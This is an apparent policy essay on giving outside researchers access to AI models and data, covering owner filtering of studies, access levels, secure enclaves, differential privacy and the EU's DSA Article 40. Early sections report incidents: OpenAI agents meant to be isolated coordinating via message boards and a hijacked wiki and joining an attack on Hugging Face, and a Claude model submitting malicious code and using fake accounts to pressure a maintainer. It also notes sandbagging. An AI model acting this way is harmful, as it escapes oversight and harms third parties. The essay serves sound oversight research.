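Owners sometimes allow damaging results to be published. METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, but it invited them back twice, the second time to give them more complete transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

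Anthropic has also allowed criticism of its safety claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size. METR reviewed a later risk report in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

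Britain's AI Security Institute has also published unflattering findings about Claude. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents created fake human identities during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. However, the evidence came from the institute's own test, so Anthropic did not control it the way it controls user logs and internal documents.

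These reports show that owners admit some unfriendly research, but they are weaker evidence that owners admit all the research that matters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI was letting outsiders examine something already public. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. Most of the critical findings also come from METR or a government institute, so they are little evidence of how a company would respond if an unknown sociologist asked to study its chatbot.

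### How selection can hide faults

An owner could publish honest criticism and still give a false impression. Suppose, for example, that researchers submit 100 proposals, 30 of which would uncover a serious fault, and the owner can guess roughly which ones. It admits 90% of the other 70 but only 20% of those 30.

| Proposals | Would find a serious fault | Would find none | Total | Share that would find a fault |
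|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Admitted | 6 | 63 | 69 | 9% |
| Refused | 24 | 7 | 31 | 77% |

Of the 69 studies the public sees, six, or 9%, report a serious fault, while the true share is 30%. Every published study is honest, and the owner can cite the six critical ones as proof of its openness. A few damaging reports therefore can't show whether owners filter research, because even a strong filter lets some through.

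The distortion comes from the gap between the two admission rates. If the owner admitted 20% of each kind of proposal, the public would see only 20 studies, but six of them, the correct 30%, would report a fault. If the owner instead admitted 90% of the harmless projects and 60% of the others, the public would see 81 studies, and 18 of them, or 22%, would report a fault.

A reader who knew the two rates could correct for the filter. In the original example, a harmless project is 4.5 times as likely to get in as one that would find a fault. Multiplying the six critical studies by 4.5 gives 27. Adding the 63 studies that found nothing makes 90, so the corrected share of critical studies is 30%. In practice, only the owner knows which projects it has refused, and even the owner can't be sure what those projects would have found.

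Real owners will often guess wrong about where a project will lead, which would weaken the filter. Ordinary caution could also create the filter, without any bad motive, because projects that ask for user logs, weights or models without safeguards may be both riskier to admit and more likely to find something.

So far, the evidence supports only part of the claim about owners. AI companies clearly shape outside research through deadlines, scope and redactions, and social media companies have ended access that researchers relied on. How often AI companies refuse important projects is unknown. Owners could make this easier to study by publishing a register of the proposals they receive, with each decision and the reason for it.

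### Whether access can be safe

Some refusals would be justified if access were dangerous. NTIA identifies three main risks: researchers could face legal claims, companies could lose trade secrets or the controls that prevent misuse, and people whose data the researchers study could lose their privacy. Beers and Toner argue that owners can no longer use privacy or security as a conclusive excuse, and the Dailymotion pilot gives this view some support for user logs.

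The evidence on model weights is weaker. In their secure enclave trial, Anthropic and the British institute used only the open-weight GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. Once they had loaded both, the evaluation took less than two hours. Beers and Toner accept that the largest models would require significant engineering work.

Attackers can also target researchers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A university department without security staff would probably be an easier target. A law could therefore begin with projects that run on the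 owner's servers and give the researcher only the results.

### What a duty might add or deter

Companies that admit evaluators voluntarily might share less if the law compelled them to. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. It is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An evaluator with employee-like access can talk to staff and follow up on passing remarks. A court can order a company to hand over a log, but it can't easily make an engineer mention that a more revealing log exists.

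Compulsion could make such help scarcer, because an owner may show a trusted evaluator less if it expects that whatever it shows will lead to a legally binding request from someone else. But deep access and legal power can coexist. One organisation pointed NTIA to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

A backstop would also leave good voluntary arrangements alone, because researchers could use it only when an owner had refused or offered too little. It might even encourage them, since an owner that expected to lose before a vetting body would have a reason to agree terms first. Researchers also can't count on goodwill to last, as CrowdTangle's users discovered when Meta shut it down. Burnat and Davidson trace the platforms' restrictions back to 2018, four years before the EU passed the DSA, which weakens any objection that the DSA caused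 the closures of 2023 and 2024.

The invented example can also illustrate the possible effects of lost goodwill. Of the 31 refused projects, 24 would have found a serious fault. Suppose a vetting body forced the owner to admit a third of the 31, including a third of the 24, which would add about eight findings of serious faults. Suppose also that the owner then halved its voluntary admissions and nobody challenged the new refusals. The total would fall from 69 studies to about 45, but the number reporting a serious fault would rise from six to 11. Whether this is an improvement depends on the value of the lost studies. Some would have given the public justified reassurance, and others might have led to better products or safeguards.

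Deep research is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits during the Hugging Face investigation, 400 times the usual grant from OpenAI's or Anthropic's researcher programme. Most academic projects would need far less, but somebody would still have to pay. Researchers would have little reason to economise if owners had to cover every cost, but if researchers had to pay, only rich institutions could make much use of the law. Hatheway suggests a mixture of public and philanthropic funding.

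Money would not solve the shortage of staff time. OpenAI's employees answered METR's questions while the company was still investigating the attack. The people who can explain how a model was trained may also be the ones who should be fixing it. A law could limit the burden by capping how many compelled projects run at once. It could also exempt smaller companies, as Illinois does with its audits.

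An owner could also comply formally by setting up a portal with published criteria, then supplying poor data slowly. Burnat and Davidson scored platforms against the DSA's research access rules, mainly by examining policies, technical documentation and published accounts. They gave their top rating to formal programmes with published criteria, lower ratings to programmes with serious practical limits, and negative scores to platforms that broke the rules outright, for example by demanding to review research before publication. Even so, a new programme could score well before anyone had completed a study through it. A regulator would learn more by counting the approved projects, the months each researcher waited for usable data, and the resulting studies. If few studies appeared, the law might do more harm than good, because the owner could cite its compliance as evidence of openness.

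## What the owner would have to open, and how it can be kept secure

A law that orders a company to give researchers access must specify what they can access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

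*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) had earlier sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, modifying them, and getting background information such as what the training data contained. Bucknall and Trager also reviewed 66 papers on AI safety. Of the 37 by company researchers, 26 studied models that the company had built. Academics wrote 18 papers and had that kind of inside access for only one. Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed said that a lack of suitable access could decide whether they pursued a project, and all seven worked mainly in universities.

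Charnock and colleagues also count information and time as parts of access, since someone who has a model for a few days will probably find only its obvious faults.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
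| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probability of each output, and responses of the safety filters | Also the owner's testing methods and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also all internal computations and direct access to the safety filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

A research law would have to adapt these levels. They are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and leave out user logs, which a law would have to list separately. They also measure how deeply researchers can see into a model, not how much harm they could do with it. Access to models without safeguards falls under AL1, the lowest level, because the researcher sees only their outputs. A law that offered AL1 to everyone as a safe minimum would give everyone access to some of the models that are easiest to misuse.

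### What each kind of access allows and risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access adds to dangers such as theft of the model, tampering and accidental leaks. The study was done for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and 39 experts were consulted. The paper describes its ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

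Outputs are enough for many studies of behaviour, but they are more useful if the owner also supplies log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies. A researcher who sees only replies would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the researcher can calculate the answer's probability directly by adding up the values for each word.

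The main risk to the owner is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as medium. Researchers would add little to this risk if they saw only what paying customers already see, but log-probabilities can also reveal technical details such as a model's size.

The main risk of opening user logs is to users' privacy. The RUSI ratings don't cover logs either, so neither framework helps a lawmaker decide how to protect the logs.

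A model's internal computations could show whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers look for it with probes, small programs trained to recognise patterns in the network's activity. RUSI raises its rating for theft to high at this level of access, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives owners a strong reason to guard them. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

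Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not normally show, so it gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. RUSI considers the power to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access, partly because tampering could affect everyone who uses the model afterwards. That danger mostly disappears if the researcher works on a separate copy that the owner later deletes, though the researcher could still misuse the altered copy before then.

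Models with their safeguards removed help researchers tell whether a model cannot do something or merely refuses to. Britain's AI Security Institute has already received versions of OpenAI's models that do not refuse requests, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A dishonest researcher could use such versions to plan a cyberattack, so vetting researchers matters more here than any technical protection.

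Outsiders can warn about a model before the public is exposed to it only if they can study it before release. But unreleased models contain the owner's newest trade secrets, and a long study could delay a release. The Code of Practice treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Stolen passwords or keys, and accounts that stay open after a project ends, make every type of access more dangerous, according to RUSI. The theft of METR's API key is one example. Owners can reduce both risks with physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically. Copies of a model are harder to control because they leave the owner's servers. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Such leaks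 are another reason to begin with projects that run on the owner's servers.

### Remote queries, reading rooms and added noise

With a remote query, like those in the Dailymotion pilot, the researcher sends code to the data and gets back only the answer. But answers can reveal private information. Suppose a researcher asks how many chatbot users in a small town discussed a rare illness, then asks the same question but leaves out people aged 43. If the answers are eight and seven, and the town has only one user aged 43, the researcher now knows that this person discussed the illness.

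Supervised work on the owner's premises deals with this by controlling the researcher. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and personnel checks among the measures other industries routinely use. Supervised work is slow and expensive, but it may be the only good option for researchers who must read whole conversations, for example to see how a chatbot reinforced a user's delusion over several weeks.

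For statistics, differential privacy is usually better. It adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's records were missing. Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in one person's records. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. One person can change a count of users by at most one, so the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about three users. This hardly matters if the true count is 10,000, but it hides the difference between a count of seven and a count of eight.

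Differential privacy protects people less with each question answered. One person's records can make a single answer at ε = 0.5 at most about 1.6 times as likely. Ten such answers have a combined ε of up to 5, which raises that limit to about 148 times. Someone therefore has to cap the number of questions, and researchers who study the same log may have to share the allowance. Differential privacy also does not protect the owner's weights.

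### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave protects data while a computer is processing it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company operating the machine cannot read it.

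Researchers also need to know what software is running inside. They find out through attestation, which *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The researcher compares them with the hashes of software they have inspected, and sends in their data only if they all match. The report includes a random number from the researcher, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

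With an enclave, the researcher still has to trust the chip maker and believe that it will not work with the cloud company against them.

### The trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute tested an enclave in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of one of its private models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of a secret test.

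Each organisation kept its material on its own server. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of that material, as in OpenMined's usual workflow, but this time both organisations had to read and sign the code. They could also check the enclave, which ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The two servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave, which ran the code, released the results to the researcher and shut down.

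The trial team gives more precise figures than the "under two hours" that Beers and Toner report. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it on five rows of data took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. People spent nearly all of that time on approvals, and the computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and run it without either seeing the other's material. It could not show that real secrets would be safe, because both the model and the questions were public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full design, which the owner of a closed model would normally want to hide.

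Size is another limitation. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion weights and fits easily on one chip, while leading models run on many chips. The trial team warned that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about a model, and said this problem still needed research.

Anthropic took part willingly and could have refused to sign the code. To compel access, a law would have to let a vetting body approve the code in the owner's place and require the owner to load the model.

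### Larger tests since then

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

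This time the owner wanted to keep its code secret as well as its weights. OpenMined's software lets the owner black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Evaluators can hide parts of their code in the same way. This would be valuable under a research law, because the owner could otherwise read a critic's code and see what the critic was looking for.

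The method did not fully work for Gemini, which relied on too much of Google's proprietary code. AVERI was told that it could not inspect everything, and accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation reports, so AVERI depended partly on Google for the proof that Google could not read its prompts. Willing partners may be comfortable with that dependence, but a researcher would have more reason to worry about it if the owner had been forced to take part.

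The test used a single H100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from an older generation than Google's best. The evaluators saw only the model's outputs.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a larger and deeper test. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain examined the internal computations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, inside enclaves on eight chips. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. The enclaves slowed the work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. Most of the extra delay arose because the inspection software makes the main processor send instructions to the AI chips one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic.

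However, anyone can download GLM-5.1's weights, so Pour Demain had no owner's secrets to protect when it looked inside this large model. Google's test protected a closed model but did not involve looking inside it. A researcher who wants to inspect a large closed model would need both kinds of protection at once.

### Whether security is still a good reason to refuse

Beers and Toner claim that owners have lost their "conclusive excuses." By this they mean that an owner can still cite privacy, security or intellectual property, but has to explain why the available protections would not work for the project in question.

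For the most part, owners can share statistics from user logs securely. Remote queries have worked on real company data, and differential privacy can limit what the answers reveal. Owners can also securely share ordinary outputs, which they already sell. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2, an access level that includes fine-tuning, clearly feasible for the leading companies.

The trial team's warning about timing leaks suggests that Beers and Toner go too far when they write that the foundational research problems of scaling up enclaves have been solved. Enclaves can also have ordinary faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of the enclaves in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages with AI. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Meta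 has far more security staff than most vetting bodies will have, so a law should require an independent review of any enclave before researchers use it.

But an owner cannot refuse all white-box research just because enclaves are immature. The weights could stay on the owner's servers, where the owner already has to protect them from thieves and its own staff. The researcher would send in a probe and receive only its scores. Raw internal data would be riskier to release, because it can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. An enclave mainly adds protection for the researcher, who can hide the test from the owner and check that the right code ran. Many projects could do without the secrecy, though they would then have to trust the owner's results.

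The protections are weakest against misuse of models without safeguards. An enclave can keep the weights from leaking, but a malicious researcher can still get the instructions they want from the model. For these models, security could remain a good reason to refuse anyone who has not passed strict vetting.

### Who pays for the computing

In the procedure that OpenMined's software follows, one side rents the enclave and can turn it off. An owner who rented the enclave for a compelled study could therefore stop the study at an awkward moment, so it may be safer for the vetting body to rent it.

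A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that even simple experiments through an API became expensive when they had to be large enough for statistically significant results. An enclave adds little to the cost of studying a model's outputs, but it could add about a third to the cost of inspecting its internals. For a project that needed $30,000 of rented computing time, that would be roughly $10,000.

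Staff time may matter more than either. In their report on the Gemini test, Trask and colleagues cite the earlier GPT-2 trial as evidence that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, are now the main obstacle. Standard contracts and a library of approved code would help, since reviewers would not have to start again with each project. The owner could reasonably pay to prepare its own logs and models, while a public research fund paid for the computing, which would give the fund a reason to turn down wasteful experiments.

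### Whether the model studied is the model in use

Researchers sometimes do not know which model they are studying. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming it had been trained with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the assumption was wrong, so the explanations no longer applied.

An owner could also deliberately give researchers a better-behaved model than the one the public uses. When Beers and Toner wrote, checks against such swaps were only a possible future feature of OpenMined's system. Attestation can now provide part of the proof that the models match. The owner would publish a hash of the weights behind its public service, and the enclave would confirm that the researcher's copy had the same hash.

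The owner could still publish the hash of one model and serve another. To prevent this, the public service would have to run in an enclave too, which is becoming possible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and lets anyone check which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved. The instructions matter because changing them can make the same weights behave quite differently.

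A simpler check is to send the same prompts to the research copy and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service. If the answers differ more than chance and the known filters can explain, the researcher has grounds to complain. Models change during a long study, so the law should require owners to keep the studied version available until other researchers have had time to repeat the work.

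Researchers also need a way to check that the logs are complete, since an owner could remove embarrassing conversations before a study. Volunteers could donate copies of their chats, and the researchers would look for those chats in the owner's log. If any were missing, the log would be incomplete.

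## The European law that already compels access

Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to get data from very large online services. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator can require a service to give a vetted researcher data that the public cannot see. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the service itself for data that is already public.

The public route has applied since 2023. The vetted route first needed a delegated act, a follow-up law in which the European Commission fills in the details of an existing one. The Commission promised researchers "unprecedented access to platforms' internal data" in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The delegated act took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Lawmakers wrote the DSA with social media and online shops in mind, but since August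 2026 its strictest tier has also included ChatGPT.

### Which services, risks and researchers it covers

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each service. It had designated 25 by 2025, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on August 31, 2026.

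This threshold depends on how many Europeans use a service, not on what its model can do. A chatbot with a modest model could therefore qualify even though a much more capable chatbot with few European users would not.

The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU or to assessing what the service does about them. Article 34 of the DSA lists these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, media pluralism, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The list is much broader than the catastrophic risks covered by the American audit laws. A psychologist who suspects that a chatbot makes some users' delusions worse could rely on the risk to mental well-being. A computer scientist who wants to know how neural networks represent false statements would have more trouble qualifying,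 because the project must concern a risk to people in the EU.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because most of the large services have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises the seven conditions in Article 40(8). Applicants must show that they:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. are independent of commercial interests;
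3. have disclosed who funds the research;
4. can keep the data secure and confidential, and have described how;
5. need the data, for the period requested, and are asking for no more than the project justifies;
6. will use it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
7. will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Approval covers one project and the data specified for it, so a vetted researcher with a second question has to apply again. A study that compares several services needs a separate application for each. Researchers do not have to live in the EU, as Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS explained in a conference talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026). They do not necessarily have to work at a university either, because EU law counts some nonprofits as research organisations.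 The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first applications.

### From application to data

Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that supervises online services under the DSA. Researchers apply through an EU portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the service is based. The coordinator in the researchers' country passes the application on with an initial assessment, but the coordinator in the service's country makes the decision, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research body within the Commission.

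| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator in the service's country | 80 working days |
| Ask for changes to the data request | Service | 15 days after receiving it |
| Rule on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Provide the data | Service | A "reasonable period" set in the request |

The coordinator can ask for more information while an application is pending. The *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission, gives Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán its powers and requires applicants to supply this information by the date the regulator sets.

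If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the service a reasoned request, which legally compels it to give access. The request specifies the data, the deadline and how the researcher will get access. According to Stieffatre's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, the coordinator also decides on the technical, legal and organisational arrangements. For example, it could let a researcher download anonymous statistics but keep private conversations on a protected server.

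The service may then submit an amendment request on limited grounds, and the dispute can go to mediation. A service that thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal separately under Irish broadcasting law, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson. Once the researcher has access, the coordinator monitors whether they keep to the terms and can withdraw access at any time.

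Eighty working days is about 16 weeks. A dispute over amendments could bring the total to 20 weeks, not counting any mediation or the time the service has to deliver the data. That is quick enough for a doctoral project but too slow for research on an election already under way.

### The lighter rule for public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone could see in a service's interface, such as public posts. Applicants must be studying systemic risks, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. They do not have to meet the other vetting conditions, such as belonging to a research organisation, so journalists at nonprofits can qualify.

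The service handles these applications for public data itself. Coimisiún na Meán says it cannot make the request on a researcher's behalf, and it expects researchers to check whether public data would be enough before they apply for vetted status. The service therefore makes the first decision on who qualifies, as it does under voluntary access, but it must apply the law's criteria and can be fined or sued if it applies them wrongly.

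Confusing the two routes makes the vetted one look more successful than it is. A WIRED article from July 2026, which Too Long Didn't Read reposted as *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, describes a German project that tracked 46 applications under the DSA and counted 20 approvals and 14 rejections. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. The platforms made these decisions, so the applications must have been mainly for public data.

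The project relies on researchers to report the results of their own applications, and its coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher. TikTok says it approved 130 applications from the EU in the second half of 2025 alone, which suggests that the project's data includes only a small part of the total.

### The first year of vetted access

Demand for non-public data looked strong before the vetted route opened. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers in the second quarter of 2025 about their needs and the barriers they expected, and published the results that September as *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). According to *The DSA two year on and what's next*, a summary by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 of the researchers planned to apply within the first 12 months and expected to submit 602 requests in total. They expected to submit almost six each,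 partly because each service needs its own application. The firm said large social media and video platforms were likely to receive many of the requests.

By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, coordinators across the EU had received only 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is 8% of the number that the survey's respondents alone had expected to submit in a year. Most of the 49 sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The survey probably overstated demand, since researchers who answer a survey about data access are likely to be unusually keen to get it, and stating an intention takes much less work than writing an application. But some researchers may also have been waiting to see whether other applications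 succeeded.

Victor Alamercery, who works on DSA cases at the Commission, said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access, though national regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Matheson reported around the same time that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet issued a reasoned request. On September 16, Weller told an audience that coordinators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns.

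Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) seem to contradict this in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, published the same month. They write that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted-researcher access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. But AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had made a request, in the first week of the new rules. Weller's statement is also the more recent of the two accounts, so Vermeulen and Lemoine probably meant that AlgorithmWatch was using the procedure for requesting access.

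### Goanta and Iamnitchi's application

In November 2024 Calin Georgescu, a little-known politician, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after posts promoting him spread widely on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court later annulled the result. Legal scholar Catalina Goanta and two computer scientists, including Adriana Iamnitchi, applied for TikTok's data to study how influencers and livestreamers had made money from political content during the campaign.

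In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their request for TikTok data. Some of the data was public but hard to collect with TikTok's existing tools, such as posts with particular hashtags. They also asked for non-public data, including how often people had shared posts outside TikTok, which content users had reported, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

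The team seemed well qualified. Its members worked at two Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work. Their subject was relevant because the Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks.

They applied to the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. On February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later, Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. It found that the team had not:

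- proved that they qualified as researchers;
- explained sufficiently that they were independent of commercial interests;
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and the periods they had asked for;
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when doing so.

The remaining two conditions are that researchers disclose their funding and study systemic risk. The regulator therefore appears to have accepted the research question but rejected the evidence that the team could be trusted with the data.

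The researchers worked full time at universities but could not prove it, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Irish law governed the whole case, although the researchers had expected Dutch administrative law to apply because they had applied in the Netherlands. The Dutch coordinator's assessment was a non-binding opinion.

Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had written their application as if it were for a grant, when they needed to prepare a legal case. A coordinator needs stronger evidence than a research funder would, because its decision can be challenged in court. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and information security staff from the start. Researchers at different universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leaks. Few academics have ready access to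 all these people, and small nonprofits may employ none of them.

They also admit that they applied too early, before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much guidance, and partly to see how the system worked. Coimisiún na Meán published its guidance for applicants in the month it rejected them. According to Weller, coordinators now go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, so a later team might have been able to replace its documents. The case is therefore weak evidence about how the regulator will treat good applications. But people who had studied Article 40 for years failed most of its conditions, so a team new to the law would probably need help.

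The WIRED article says that TikTok denied the request. But TikTok had no power to decide it under Article 40(4), and the application never became a reasoned request that TikTok could contest. TikTok says it acted against more than 27,000 fake accounts in a network promoting Georgescu and a Romanian party, but that it did not know who ran the network. Iamnitchi believes the data might have helped her team identify who had created and profited from such content.

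Even with a successful application, publishing the results might have been difficult. The DSA requires vetted researchers to publish them, but the researchers may not be allowed to show the underlying data to anyone outside the team. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that peer reviewers could not then check or reproduce the findings, and suggest that very sensitive research may need a new form of review. A study of chatbot conversations would have the same problem.

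### The fine on X

Coordinators vet the researchers, but the Commission enforces companies' duty to give them data. It first issues preliminary findings, and the company can then inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far, it has used these powers only in cases about access to public data. No reasoned request has been issued under the vetted route, so no service could have disobeyed one.

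In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to X's failures on researcher access. The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and used its terms of service to ban them from collecting public data independently.

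The decision also settled some questions for other services. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes that a service may not use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban scraping (copying information from web pages with software). The Commission also rejected X's narrow interpretation of systemic risk.

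X appealed in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial". It still had to submit a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted in July. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to screen applications faster and more accurately. It will also change its terms so that they no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

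The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, considered some of the changes adequate but found the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

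Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors of systemic risk under the DSA have mostly checked procedures, and that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits. A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a critical one, and the Illinois and Massachusetts measures would share this problem.

Bekavac and Palmieri also tested whether approved researchers get the data they need. They set up artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded every post the platforms recommended to those accounts. They then used Meta's and TikTok's research tools to search for the same posts.

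Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and political posts disappeared at about twice that rate. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the platform sends to a user's browser with each post. Many of the missing details, such as moderation labels, would show how the platform had treated a post.

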